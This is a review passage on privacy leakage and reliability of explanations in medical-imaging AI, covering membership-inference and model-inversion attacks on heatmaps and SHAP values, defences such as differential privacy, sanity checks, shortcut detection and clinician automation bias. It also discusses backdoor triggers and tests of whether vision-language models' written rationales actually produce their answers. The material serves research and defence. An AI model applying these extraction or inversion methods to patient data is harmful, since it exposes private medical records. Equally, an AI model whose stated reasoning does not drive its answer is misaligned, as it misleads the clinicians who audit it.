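*Privacy Risks and Preservation Methods in Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Allana, Kankanhalli and Dara, 2025) names overfitting as a main cause of membership leakage. A model overfits when it learns its training records too closely and performs worse on new ones. That explanation fits the results for the four tables of records but not for the images, where the models overfitted badly and the attack still failed. Shokri and colleagues explain that gradient variance fluctuates so much from image to image that it hides any difference between members and non-members.

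They also combined explanations with the loss, which measures how far the prediction is from the true label. They found no evidence that explanations revealed anything more once the attacker knew the loss. By Oksuz and colleagues' measure, the added leakage was about zero.

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Please Tell Me More*, succeeded on images with a different approach. They used the heatmap to alter each image, starting with either the most or the least important pixels, and recorded how quickly the model lost confidence. Removing the important pixels usually lowered confidence more for training images than for new ones. The attacker knew the model's architecture and had similar images to train a substitute model.

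Oksuz and colleagues cite an AUC of 0.915 to 0.931 as the representative result for this attack, with 2.2% to 3.7% of members found at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. At that rate, the attacker would wrongly flag one of every 1,000 non-members. If the attacker tested equal numbers of members and non-members, about 96% or 97% of those flagged would be members. If only one candidate in 100 were a member, a test of 1,000 members and 99,000 non-members would flag 22 to 37 members and about 99 non-members, so only 18% to 27% of those flagged would be members.

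However, these figures come from a test in which the attacker calculated the heatmaps from the substitute model. Liu and colleagues also ran the attack with the target model's own heatmaps and with no heatmaps at all. In the last case they altered patches of similar colour and texture. The results for the images with 100 classes were:

| Heatmaps used | AUC | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
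|---|---|---|
| From the target model | 0.932 to 0.940 | 4.3% to 5.2% |
| From the attacker's substitute | 0.915 to 0.931 | 2.2% to 3.7% |
| None | 0.935 | 3.9% |

The target's heatmaps helped the attack find only 4 to 13 more members per 1,000, and it found fewer with the substitute's heatmaps than with none. Under the same assumptions about the attacker, older attacks that used only the model's output found at most 0.5% of members, so most of the improvement over them on these images probably came from the repeated queries. Another older attack found 5.8% without heatmaps, but it requires a large additional dataset. The heatmaps mattered more on CINIC-10, another collection of everyday photographs, where the attack found 1.8% to 2.2% of members with them. Without them it found 0.5%, which matched the best older attack under the same assumptions.

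Huang and colleagues found stronger evidence that heatmaps can be informative on their own. They took vision transformers already trained on a large general collection of images and fine-tuned them on pictures of everyday objects, food, house numbers and traffic signs. Their best attack used only the sum of the absolute values in each explanation. On the everyday objects, it found 9.3% of members at a 0.1% false-positive rate, compared with 5.4% for a strong attack based on the loss. This comparison does not measure what the heatmap adds to the loss, but it shows that hiding the probabilities may not protect patients if the system still returns detailed explanations.

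The EEG result is closer to medicine. Ezzeddine, Zammar and colleagues (2026) found in *Explanations Leak* that adding counterfactuals to a membership attack raised its accuracy from 58% to 77%. But they used EEGs rather than scans, and counterfactuals rather than the heatmaps found in imaging products.

Explanations that show similar past cases can disclose training records directly. Shokri and colleagues also tested explanations that return the most influential training records. A training record often appeared in its own explanation, which revealed that it was in the training set. For data with many features, an attacker could reconstruct almost the whole training set, and records from minority groups were at high risk. An imaging product that shows similar cases from the user's own hospital reveals little that its clinicians could not already see. Showing those cases to other hospitals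 requires much stronger protection, because a scan still contains private information after the name is removed.

### Reconstructing the input

Some explanations contain the input in a form that an attacker can calculate backwards. For a linear model with independent features, the Shapley value that SHAP estimates for feature $i$ is $\phi_i=w_i(x_i-\bar{x}_i)$, where $\bar{x}_i$ is the feature's average. Someone who knows the weight and the average can recover the patient's value:

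$$x_i=\bar{x}_i+\frac{\phi_i}{w_i}.$$

If the average age is 50, a linear model's weight for age is 0.02 per year and the explanation attributes 0.4 to age, the patient is 70. Oksuz and colleagues describe a proof that attackers can recover private values exactly from explanations of linear regression, and experiments in which attackers estimated private values from explanations produced by Google, Microsoft and IBM's commercial services. In those experiments, the attackers used their own queries to learn how explanations relate to private values, then applied what they learned to another person's explanation.

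Images require a less direct method. In *Exploiting Explanations for Model Inversion Attacks*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a network to predict the original image from the model's prediction and its saliency map. The network includes connections that preserve the map's spatial layout, so a bright area in the map can guide the same area of the reconstruction. Oksuz and colleagues report that the reconstructions were better with the maps than with predictions alone, and better still with maps for several classes. Zhao and colleagues used images such as faces, not medical scans.

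In the scenarios considered, an attacker had intercepted the explanations, taken them from breached storage or found them on social media. The method can also work when the system provides no explanation, because the attacker can train a substitute model that generates one. This makes it hard for a vendor to eliminate the risk by removing heatmaps.

Hospitals usually overlay the heatmap on the scan, so a thief who steals the combined image doesn't need to reconstruct the scan. Inversion matters more when a company deletes the scan but keeps the heatmap in a log, or sends the heatmap to someone who isn't allowed to see the scan. A coarse Grad-CAM map probably contains too little detail to reproduce a small lesion, though an attacker's neural network could fill the gaps with typical anatomy.

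Success would also be hard to judge because chest radiographs look much alike, so a reconstruction could have a high SSIM with the patient's scan just by resembling an average chest. Oksuz and colleagues recommend testing whether a reconstruction reveals an identity or a sensitive attribute, as well as measuring how similar it looks. They report in their review that attackers could infer race or sex from explanations of tabular models even when the models had not received that information, because other features were correlated with it.

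### Making the explanations less revealing

*DeepLeak* (Ben Hmida, Sbeih and colleagues, 2026) measured membership leakage from 15 explanation methods and then tried to reduce it. The attacker saw only the explanations. On a collection of everyday images, an attack that trained its substitute model in the usual way found 0.07% to 0.52% of training-set members at a 0.1% false-positive rate. A revised attack found 0.95% to 45%, but the attacker already had some of the target's training images, and the researchers reported the best of 20 runs. Without that overlap, the revised attack still found 0.9% to 9% across the seven methods they retested.

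For some methods, the researchers reduced leakage by choosing different settings. For others, they limited extreme values, set weak ones to zero and added random noise. They report that these changes reduced leakage by 46.5% to 95% and usefulness by at most 3.3% on average. On the everyday images, leakage from Grad-CAM fell from 0.95% to zero. With integrated gradients on traffic signs, the attack still found 15.9% of members, down from 43.5%.

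The researchers measured usefulness by how little an explanation changes when the image changes slightly. A blank heatmap would score perfectly on this measure, so the score does not show whether the altered explanations remained faithful to the model. The researchers also provide no formal guarantee against leakage, so an attacker who adapts to the changes might recover some of the lost information. A hospital would need to test both faithfulness and leakage on its own type of scan.

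Differential privacy offers a formal guarantee. It adds randomness to training so that no single record can affect the result too much. For training sets $D$ and $D'$ that differ by one record, a training method $T$ must satisfy

$$\Pr[T(D)\in S]\le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[T(D')\in S]+\delta$$

for every set $S$ of possible models. A smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy, and $\delta$ is a small allowance for failure. The guarantee limits the share of members an attacker can find to about $e^\varepsilon$ times the false-positive rate. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the limit is about 0.7% for $\varepsilon=2$. For $\varepsilon=8$ the same calculation gives more than 100%, so the guarantee provides practically no protection at that error rate, although the added noise may still defeat known attacks.

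The cost in accuracy varied widely. Liu and colleagues trained a network on the images with 100 classes:

| $\varepsilon$ | Loss of accuracy | Members found at a 0.1% false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| 200,000 | 11.3 percentage points | 0.2% |
| 1,000 | 28.8 percentage points | 0.1% |
| 100 | 34.7 percentage points | 0.1% |

All three values of $\varepsilon$ are far too large for a meaningful formal guarantee, yet the attack's success fell to about the level of guessing. Even at the weakest setting, the heatmaps were no more informative than the output of an edge detector that ignores the model.

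Huang and colleagues had better results with $\varepsilon$ between 0.5 and 8. Their attacks performed close to the level of guessing, and they report that the models kept their accuracy. They fine-tuned existing models instead of training new ones, so the network probably had less to learn from the private images and the noise reduced its accuracy less. They did not study how differential privacy affected the quality of the explanations. For medical imaging, fine-tuning looks like the more promising approach, but developers would have to check both diagnostic accuracy and the faithfulness of the explanations.

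The guarantee covers any explanation calculated only from the protected model, but not explanations that use the original records again. Ben Hmida and colleagues tested ProtoDash, which explains a prediction by showing representative examples, on a model trained with differential privacy. On everyday images, the attack still found 13.8% of members, compared with 14.9% without that protection. A system that displays similar past scans would need separate protection for the stored cases.

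Differential privacy also does not protect patients whose scans the model processes after training, or prevent someone from copying the model. Protecting only the predictions is not enough either. Liu and colleagues tested MemGuard, which alters a model's probabilities to disrupt membership attacks, and their attack still reached an AUC of 0.872 to 0.885 because the heatmaps were unprotected.

Query limits and monitoring can slow an attacker who needs many answers, but they help less when ten detailed explanations are enough or when the attacker spreads queries over several accounts. For stored reports, Oksuz and colleagues recommend access controls, encryption, limits on how long an organisation keeps them, and logs of who opened them. Hospitals already use such measures for scans, and they should treat a heatmap or a table of feature scores as patient data too, even without the original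 scan attached.

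## Tests of explanations with no attacker present

A clinician can recognise a manipulated explanation only if it looks different from an unmanipulated one. The experiments described so far measured how far an attacker can move a heatmap, but not how reliable heatmaps are without an attacker. If unmanipulated heatmaps often miss the disease, or change whenever a vendor retrains the network, then a red patch in an odd place is weak evidence of an attack.

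### Heatmaps from networks with random weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) reasoned that, at a minimum, a map that explains what a network has learned should change a great deal once that learning is erased. They took trained networks, including the photograph classifier Inception v3, and replaced the weights with random numbers layer by layer, starting at the output. After each step they compared the new map with the original.

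The input gradient and Grad-CAM passed because their maps changed substantially when the network's weights were randomized. Guided backpropagation, which calculates a gradient but discards negative values at every ReLU, failed because its maps hardly changed even when all the weights were random. Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies a guided backpropagation map by a Grad-CAM map, also failed. A developer could not use either of the methods that failed to find out what a network had learned.

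Integrated gradients and the gradient multiplied by the image gave a mixed result. The signs of the scores became random almost immediately, but the outline of a photographed bird remained visible after the researchers had randomised several blocks of layers. A linear model shows why. Its attribution to pixel $i$ is $x_iw_i$, and if the weights are random draws from one distribution, then

$$\mathbb{E}\,|x_iw_i| = |x_i|\;\mathbb{E}\,|w_i|.$$

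A map of absolute values therefore reproduces, on average, the brightness of the image. On a chest radiograph, it would show ribs and lung borders, which a reader might take as a sign that the network had learned anatomy.

In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels before training. The networks memorised the false labels but did no better than chance on new images. Guided backpropagation still highlighted most of a handwritten digit, much as it did for a network trained on the correct labels. The maps looked very similar to the output of an edge detector, a filter that finds outlines without any network or training data.

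These failures matter in medicine because developers have relied on the methods that failed. Fayaz and colleagues describe a COVID-19 detector whose developers used Guided Grad-CAM heatmaps to validate its results.

However, a failure may depend on the images as well as the method. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the test on images with two objects, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed this version because it highlighted the relevant object and its maps looked different from those for a random network. The plain gradient also passed.

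Passing these checks is also a low standard, and Sarpong and Commey call them necessary but not sufficient. A program that coloured pixels at random, using the network's weights as the random seed, would pass every time even though its output explained nothing.

### Eight methods on chest radiographs

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, tested eight saliency methods on two public collections of chest radiographs, one of 10,675 images with doctors' outlines of pneumothorax and the other of 14,863 images with boxes around pneumonia. They checked whether the maps located the disease, whether they depended on the trained weights, and whether they stayed the same when another network performed the same task.

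To measure how well a map located the disease, they treated each pixel's score as a prediction that the pixel lay inside the doctor's outline and calculated the area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC). Precision is the share of highlighted pixels that lie inside the outline, and recall is the share of the outline that the map highlights. A perfect map scores 1, while a map of random scores gets roughly the fraction of the image that the outline covers. Because this baseline depends on the outline's size, scores for the two diseases are not directly comparable.

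| Source of the map | AUPRC, pneumothorax | AUPRC, pneumonia |
|---|---|---|
| A network trained to locate the disease | 0.404 | 0.596 |
| XRAI, the best saliency method | 0.224 | 0.519 |
| The average of earlier outlines, identical for every patient | 0.142 | 0.465 |
| Smoothed integrated gradients, the worst saliency method | 0.024 | 0.160 |

The most revealing comparison is with the average outline, which does not use the patient's scan. XRAI was the only saliency method that did significantly better than this outline. On pneumothorax, Grad-CAM, guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM did about as well as the outline, and the other four methods did significantly worse.

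Arun and colleagues also randomised the weights of their Inception v3 networks. A method passed if its maps from the original and randomised networks were less similar to each other than its maps of different radiographs were. For the last test, they compared maps from two separately trained copies of the same network (repeatability) and from two different network designs (reproducibility), requiring an SSIM of at least 0.5. The table shows the datasets on which each method passed.

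| Method | Beat the average outline | Depended on the weights | Repeatable | Reproducible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
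| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |
| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |

Guided backpropagation passed the weight test here, although it had failed on photographs. The pass mark may explain part of the difference, because the test is easier to pass when different patients' maps look alike. Chest radiographs look much alike, so maps that trace their edges do too.

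XRAI's results are the most worrying because it located disease best and gave the most consistent maps, but its maps did not change enough when the network's weights were randomized. XRAI scores whole regions of an image, and those regions may largely determine the map regardless of what the network has learned. A hospital that chose a method for its accurate and stable heatmaps could therefore get the one that reveals least about the network.

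If a product's heatmaps look different after an update, the change alone does not indicate tampering, because ordinary retraining seems able to change SmoothGrad and gradient maps at least as much as an attack does. On pneumothorax, SmoothGrad maps from two copies of the same network had an average SSIM of only 0.18, and gradient maps from two different network designs averaged 0.17. Repetto and colleagues measured higher SSIM for the same two methods after deliberate attacks, using children's chest X-rays. The comparison is rough because the studies used different images and networks.

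Two networks can reach the same finding from different features, so their maps can differ without either being wrong. Arun and colleagues accept that the maps need not agree. They compared the maps with the outputs of networks trained to outline pneumothorax. Those outputs had an SSIM of 0.98, but outlines that leave most of the image blank would score highly on that measure anyway.

### Why finding the disease does not prove faithfulness

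*Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation* (Saporta, Gui and colleagues, 2022) compared seven saliency methods with radiologists at locating ten findings. Grad-CAM was generally the best of the seven, but all of them did significantly worse than the radiologists. The gap between Grad-CAM and the radiologists was largest for findings that were small or had complicated shapes. Grad-CAM also located findings better when the network was more confident, so it tended to be least helpful in the doubtful cases, where a clinician might want to check the basis for the network's output.

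These tests measure whether a map matches a radiologist's view of the disease, which is closer to plausibility than to faithfulness. In Arun and colleagues' study, the average outline located pneumonia fairly well without any network, and SmoothGrad located it better with a randomly weighted network than with the trained one.

A faithful map can also score badly. If a network detects pneumothorax from the chest drain, a faithful map will highlight the drain, much of which lies outside the doctor's outline. Arun and colleagues acknowledge this problem. A low AUPRC might therefore mean that the map is unfaithful, or that it correctly shows a network relying on the wrong part of the image.

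A more direct test is to remove the pixels that a map ranks highest and measure how much the prediction score falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI, warns that the result depends on the size of the removed regions, what replaces them, and whether the test tracks the score for the predicted class or the true class. Replacing tissue with a plain colour, as in the skin-lesion experiment described earlier, creates an image unlike any scan, so the score may change partly because the image is unusual and not only because tissue is missing.

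Such scores can be too noisy to be useful. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared eleven explanation methods on eight networks, including vision transformers. Scores for localisation, robustness and complexity clearly separated the methods, but a score intended to measure faithfulness did not (p = 0.57). An evaluator could not have used that score to choose between the methods, although they may still have differed in faithfulness. Zhang and colleagues' prediction-saliency correlation measures only whether the map changes in step with the prediction.

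### Newer and larger networks

Recent tests give little reason to think that better networks have solved the problem. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) tested networks that classify brain tumours on MRI, using 165 images with expert outlines of the tumours, which covered 1.6% of the image on average. Depending on the network and method, Grad-CAM and its variants put between 0.25 and 6.2 times that percentage of their total score inside the tumour, so even the best combination put only about 10% there.

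The brightest point of the map fell inside the tumour in 25.5% of images with the best combination, and in fewer than 10% with many others. A reviewer who flagged every map that peaked outside the tumour would therefore flag about three-quarters of untampered maps, even with the best combination.

Tumour size explains some of this, because one cell of a 7-by-7 Grad-CAM grid covers about 2% of the image, more than the average tumour does. The maps did change when the researchers randomised the deeper layers, with correlations of 0.19 or lower between the new maps and the originals. They depended on the weights but located the disease poorly, the opposite of XRAI.

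Three-dimensional scans are harder still, because a map must also highlight the right slice. In *Medical slice transformer for improved diagnosis and explainability on 3D medical images*, a radiologist rated 150 Grad-CAM maps from a convolutional network. The maps highlighted the correct slice in 37 cases and the core of the lesion in none. The paper reports better explanations from its own transformer, whose maps show the parts of a scan it weights most heavily, but the radiologist judged only the location of the highlighted areas.

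Making networks larger does not reliably improve their explanations either. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) reports this result from tests that included chest radiographs with pneumothorax.

Some developers build the explanation into the network. Rahman, Calhoun and Plis (2026) reviewed about 409 brain-imaging studies in *Deep learning interpretability in neuroimaging* and concluded that built-in explanations still need validation. They also found that researchers often choose a method without considering its known weaknesses.

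### Whether explanations expose shortcuts

Even an imperfect map would be valuable if it showed that a network relies on something other than disease. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) reported the best-known success in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. They trained networks the way several published COVID-19 detectors had been trained. The 408 positive radiographs came from publications and websites, and the 112,120 negative ones came from a single US hospital, so any consistent difference between the two sources also separated patients with COVID-19 from those without it.

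The networks did well on new images from the same sources but lost half of their predictive performance on radiographs from other hospitals. Saliency maps sometimes highlighted the lungs, but they often highlighted the letters that mark a patient's left or right side, which differed in style between the two sources. They also highlighted arrows and the edges of the image.

DeGrave and colleagues established that the networks relied on the shortcuts by altering the radiographs, rather than from the heatmaps alone. When they swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image, the predicted odds of COVID-19 moved in the expected direction, by significantly more than when they swapped random patches of the same size. Moving the collarbone region to the top of a radiograph also raised the predicted odds, which suggests that the networks were using the patient's position.

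DeGrave and colleagues found that differences in patient position carried over between their datasets, so a network could use position as a shortcut and still do well at another hospital. Testing there could have missed this shortcut, which is one reason they consider explainable AI a prerequisite for clinical use.

A shortcut can be visible in one type of map but not in another. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models for COVID-19 detection in chest x-rays*, Grad-CAM mostly highlighted the lower lungs and the borders of the heart. The finer gradient maps also highlighted monitor wires, breathing tubes and annotations.

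Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) reached a much less favourable conclusion in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. They planted shortcuts in training images of hands, knees and dogs: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes, or a blurred background. Among the hand radiographs, for example, only those of children who had not reached puberty carried the tag. They counted a network as faulty if adding the shortcut to images from other classes switched more than 85% of them to the class paired with the shortcut, and as normal if it switched fewer than 10%.

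When the tag was present, the faulty networks' maps usually highlighted it, but the normal networks' maps usually did too. The table gives the SSIM between each map and an ideal map that highlights only the tag.

| Method | Hands, faulty network | Hands, normal network | Knees, faulty network | Knees, normal network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.49 | 0.48 |
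| Integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.63 |

For SmoothGrad on the knee images, the scores were almost equal. On the dog photographs, the input gradient highlighted the tag slightly more for the normal network (0.76) than for the faulty one (0.71). A highlighted marker is therefore a reason to test the network, as DeGrave and colleagues did, but not proof that the network uses the marker. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, even when the researchers were looking for it.

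Adebayo and colleagues also compared the two kinds of network on images without the shortcut, which may be the only images an unsuspecting reviewer sees. They concluded that the maps gave no useful warning. For three of the four methods, however, the two networks' maps of hand radiographs had an SSIM of only 0.35 to 0.39, which is weak similarity on the researchers' own scale. But Arun and colleagues found comparable differences between networks that differed only in their training run, so a reviewer could not tell from the difference alone whether one network was faulty.

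The study also included a test with 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. They rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier. Without explanations, participants who had received no warning about shortcuts gave both the normal and the faulty classifier a median of 4. With SmoothGrad maps, the faulty classifier's median fell to 3 while the normal one's stayed at 4. The explanations evidently made people more cautious about the faulty classifier, but not enough to reject it.

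Only one group rejected it, with a median of 2. These participants knew about the possible shortcuts and saw explanations that measured how strongly the classifier depended on named concepts, including the shortcut. Such explanations can test for a shortcut only if someone already suspects it and can name it.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some post-hoc explanations may be able to detect unknown shortcuts. It evaluates the explanation methods themselves, so it is a better answer to the comparisons of maps than to the experiment with people.

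The COVID-19 and planted-shortcut results are compatible. DeGrave and colleagues already had reason to suspect shortcuts because of how the training data was assembled, the shortcuts were visible in the radiographs they examined, and they could alter the images to test their suspicions. A hospital reviewing a finished product may have none of these advantages. A backdoor is even harder to find, because its trigger is a shortcut that the attacker keeps secret and that ordinary scans do not contain.

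### Whether written reasoning determines the answer

A vision-language model's written rationale may also depend little on the scan. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) tested 25 such models on images of typical and rare anatomy. Mean accuracy fell from 71% on typical images to 28% on rare ones. When a patient's kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Letting three leading models reason at greater length changed their accuracy on rare anatomy by at most four percentage points. The researchers scored the models' answers, not their rationales, but a model that answers from what it expects to see could easily justify its answer by describing a normal scan.

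A researcher can test a rationale by editing it. Suppose a model, asked whether the heart is enlarged, writes that the outline of the heart appears enlarged and then answers "yes". The researcher changes that detail to say that the heart is normal in size, leaves the rest of the rationale alone, and asks again. If the answer becomes "no", it depends on the written text. If it stays "yes", the model is probably using something else, such as the image.

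Medical models tend to follow any text they receive, so if a model's answer changes when its rationale is edited, it could be using its reasoning or just following the text it was given. Bhowal, Mahanta and colleagues (2026), in *Position, Not Provenance*, tried to distinguish the two. They tested two small medical models, LLaVA-Med and MedGemma, on questions about radiology images, and used another language model to change one clinical detail in each rationale.

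They gave the edited text back to the model in two ways. In the first, they put it in the prompt as "evidence", with an instruction to rely on it alone. In the second, they put it where the model's own reasoning would normally go, so the model only had to continue with an answer. They also tried removing the instruction, replacing the scan with a grey rectangle, and rewording the rationale without changing any clinical fact. The table shows how often the answer changed on questions where the edit should have changed it.

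| What the model received | LLaVA-Med | MedGemma |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded evidence with the same clinical facts | 1.7% | 2.8% |
| Edited evidence, with the instruction to rely on it | 36.3% | 55.9% |
| Edited evidence, without the instruction | 38.0% | 46.9% |
| Edited evidence with the instruction, but no scan | 38.7% | 68.3% |
| Edited text in place of the model's own reasoning | 76.2% | 61.6% |

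Rewording had almost no effect, so the models were responding to the clinical change. Removing the instruction did not significantly affect LLaVA-Med but lowered MedGemma's change rate by nine percentage points. About one-sixth of MedGemma's apparent dependence on the evidence was therefore due to the instruction.

Bhowal and colleagues then changed only the stated source of the text. MedGemma followed a note slightly more often when it was attributed to a senior radiologist than to a medical student (46.1% against 42.5%), while LLaVA-Med followed both at almost the same rate. LLaVA-Med changed its answers much less often when the text was labeled as the model's own earlier finding (18.4%) than when it was labeled "evidence" (38.0%). However, LLaVA-Med followed the text most readily when the text was placed where the model's own reasoning would appear.

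The researchers conclude that both models use their stated reasoning on a majority of questions, and that someone who reads it is reading what produced the answer. The experiment shows only that text placed where the reasoning goes can override the model's other evidence. It does not establish that the original reasoning produced the original answer. A model could reach an answer from the image, write reasoning to match, and still change its answer when somebody reverses that reasoning.

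Many of the edited sentences also practically stated the new answer. Edits to whether something was present or absent made up 60% of the LLaVA-Med questions and 42% of the MedGemma questions in the version that replaced the model's own reasoning. Without those questions, the share of answers that changed to the value the edit implied falls from 73.5% to about 55% for LLaVA-Med, and from 61.6% to about 52% for MedGemma. Before any edits, LLaVA-Med answered only 57% of yes-or-no questions correctly, so it may have had little visual evidence to counter the text.

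The models followed edits to the side of the body least often. Even when the edited text replaced their own reasoning, LLaVA-Med changed its answer as expected on 5 of 29 such questions and MedGemma on 18 of 38. The samples are small, but a mistake about the side can lead a surgeon to operate on the wrong one. A rationale that names the left lung is weak evidence that the model's answer depended on which lung was affected.

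Another approach is to change the model's input and check whether its rationale mentions the change. Bhowal and colleagues describe work by Moll and colleagues, who added a fake opinion from a radiologist, a leaked answer or a box on the image. Text affected the rationales more than marks on the image did, and accurate answers did not always come with good explanations.

The experiments with hidden text showed that the same sensitivity to text helps an attacker. When Bhowal and colleagues supplied the edited evidence, MedGemma's accuracy on yes-or-no questions fell from 71.8% to 47.6%. They tested only two small models on one collection of about 315 images, and no expert checked the edits, so their results do not show how faithfully today's largest models explain their answers.

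## How clinicians respond to wrong or misleading explanations

An attack on an explanation harms a patient only if someone acts differently because of it. A clinician might ignore the heatmap, or see that it makes no sense and carry on without it. Researchers have partly tested whether explanations change decisions by giving clinicians wrong advice, with and without explanations, and counting the wrong decisions. In most of these experiments, the finding itself was wrong, and the explanation either accurately reflected a bad model or was prepared by the researchers to accompany the advice.

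### How strongly wrong advice sways readers

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's advice even when other evidence contradicts it. Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, where 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. Each suggestion was a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale that helps doctors decide on next steps. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the remaining 40 were wrong.

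| Radiologists | Correct category when the suggestion was right | Correct category when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Of the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, the inexperienced radiologists categorized about two correctly on average, and the very experienced ones between five and six.

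These figures probably overstate the effect of the advice, because they compare different mammograms, and the ones with wrong suggestions may have been harder to categorise anyway. Only five of the readers were very experienced. The experiment is also not a clean test of advice without explanations, because screenshots in RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023) show that the interface included a heatmap, which could be turned off. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence that relying on AI can impair clinicians' performance and found only isolated or weakly designed studies, which leave the size and duration of the effect uncertain.

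*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography* describes a smaller experiment that, unlike the mammography study, compared readings with and without AI. Nine readers assessed the same 20 brain scans both ways. On scans where the AI had marked a harmless variation as an aneurysm, inexperienced readers called 19 of 30 readings unremarkable without the AI and only 7 of 30 with it. Moderately experienced readers went from 18 to 14, and very experienced readers stayed at 19. Experience seems to offer some protection, though in the mammography study it was far from complete.

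An AI can also mislead clinicians by failing to mark a lesion. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports an eye-tracking study in which the AI failed to flag some cancers. The readers' median sensitivity fell from 71% to 39%, and they looked at those cancers less often and for less time. An attacker might achieve a similar effect by moving a heatmap away from a lesion, since the radiologist would have less reason to look there, but the study did not test that.

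### Honest heatmaps from a biased model

If explanations protect clinicians from bad advice, they should help most when a heatmap shows that the model is relying on the wrong part of the image. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes a test of this by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues, published in 2023. In the test, 457 hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, including chest radiographs, and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

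Each participant first read two cases without AI, then six with AI predictions. The predictions came from a reasonably accurate model for three of the six cases and from a deliberately biased model for the other three. One biased model, for example, gave a high probability of pneumonia to any patient aged 80 or over. Half of the participants, chosen at random, saw heatmaps as well as predictions.

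Without AI, the participants' diagnostic accuracy was 73.0%. The table shows how it changed, in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | Prediction only | Prediction and heatmap |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonably accurate | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Deliberately biased | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

The heatmaps reduced the loss in accuracy by 2.3 points, which was not statistically significant. The confidence interval runs from −2.7 to 7.2, so the heatmaps could have made the loss slightly worse or recovered more than half of it. The experiment therefore does not prove that heatmaps are useless against a biased model. But even at the most favourable end of that range, clinicians would still have been less accurate with the biased model and heatmaps than without AI.

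These heatmaps accurately showed what the model relied on. Some highlighted areas of low bone density, which is a sign of age and irrelevant to pneumonia. A sound explanation of a wrong prediction should expose the error. Jabbour's interpretation is that clinicians have to understand what a heatmap shows before it can help them. A busy doctor who sees a highlighted patch of bone may not realize that the model has guessed the patient's age.

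If clinicians rarely act on a warning in an accurate heatmap, as this result suggests, an attacker who wants them to accept a wrong finding may have little need to forge a heatmap that hides the finding's real basis. Forgery is more useful against an auditor, or a security tool such as SentiNet, that systematically looks for such warnings. Radiologists might also do better than the participants in this study, none of whom specialised in reading images.

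### Highlighted regions and similar cases

The type of explanation also affects how people use advice. In 2022, a team led from Johns Hopkins University asked 220 US physicians (132 radiologists and 88 in internal or emergency medicine) to read eight chest radiographs each. The physicians looked at each radiograph first, then saw advice from a simulated AI system, which they could accept, modify or reject. The advice was right for six radiographs and wrong for two.

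The researchers randomly assigned each physician one of two kinds of explanation. One was a box around the region that supposedly supported the advice. The other was a typical example of the suggested diagnosis, shown beside the patient's radiograph with a note that the AI had found the two similar. Three radiologists drew the boxes and picked the examples, so the explanations didn't reflect the workings of any network, and the experiment tested how physicians react to plausible explanations.

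When the advice was right, physicians shown boxes made the correct diagnosis 92.8% of the time, compared with 85.3% for those shown similar cases. The differences were largest for hiatus hernia (97% against 80%) and rib fracture (64% against 46%). Rib fractures are easy to overlook on a chest radiograph, so a box showing where to look may help more than an image of another patient's fracture.

When the AI's advice was wrong, physicians' accuracy was 23.6% with boxes as explanations and 26.1% with similar cases, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The study had no group without explanations and no readings without AI, so it can't show how many of the wrong diagnoses the explanations caused.

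The researchers also calculated "simple trust," a measure that combines whether physicians agreed with the advice and how quickly they did so. It was higher with boxes, whether the advice was right or wrong, and the researchers warn that boxes could make people rely too much on bad advice. However, physicians with boxes spent about 20 seconds on wrong advice, compared with about 24 for those with similar cases, and their accuracy was nearly the same. The higher score for wrong advice may therefore reflect faster decisions more than additional mistakes.

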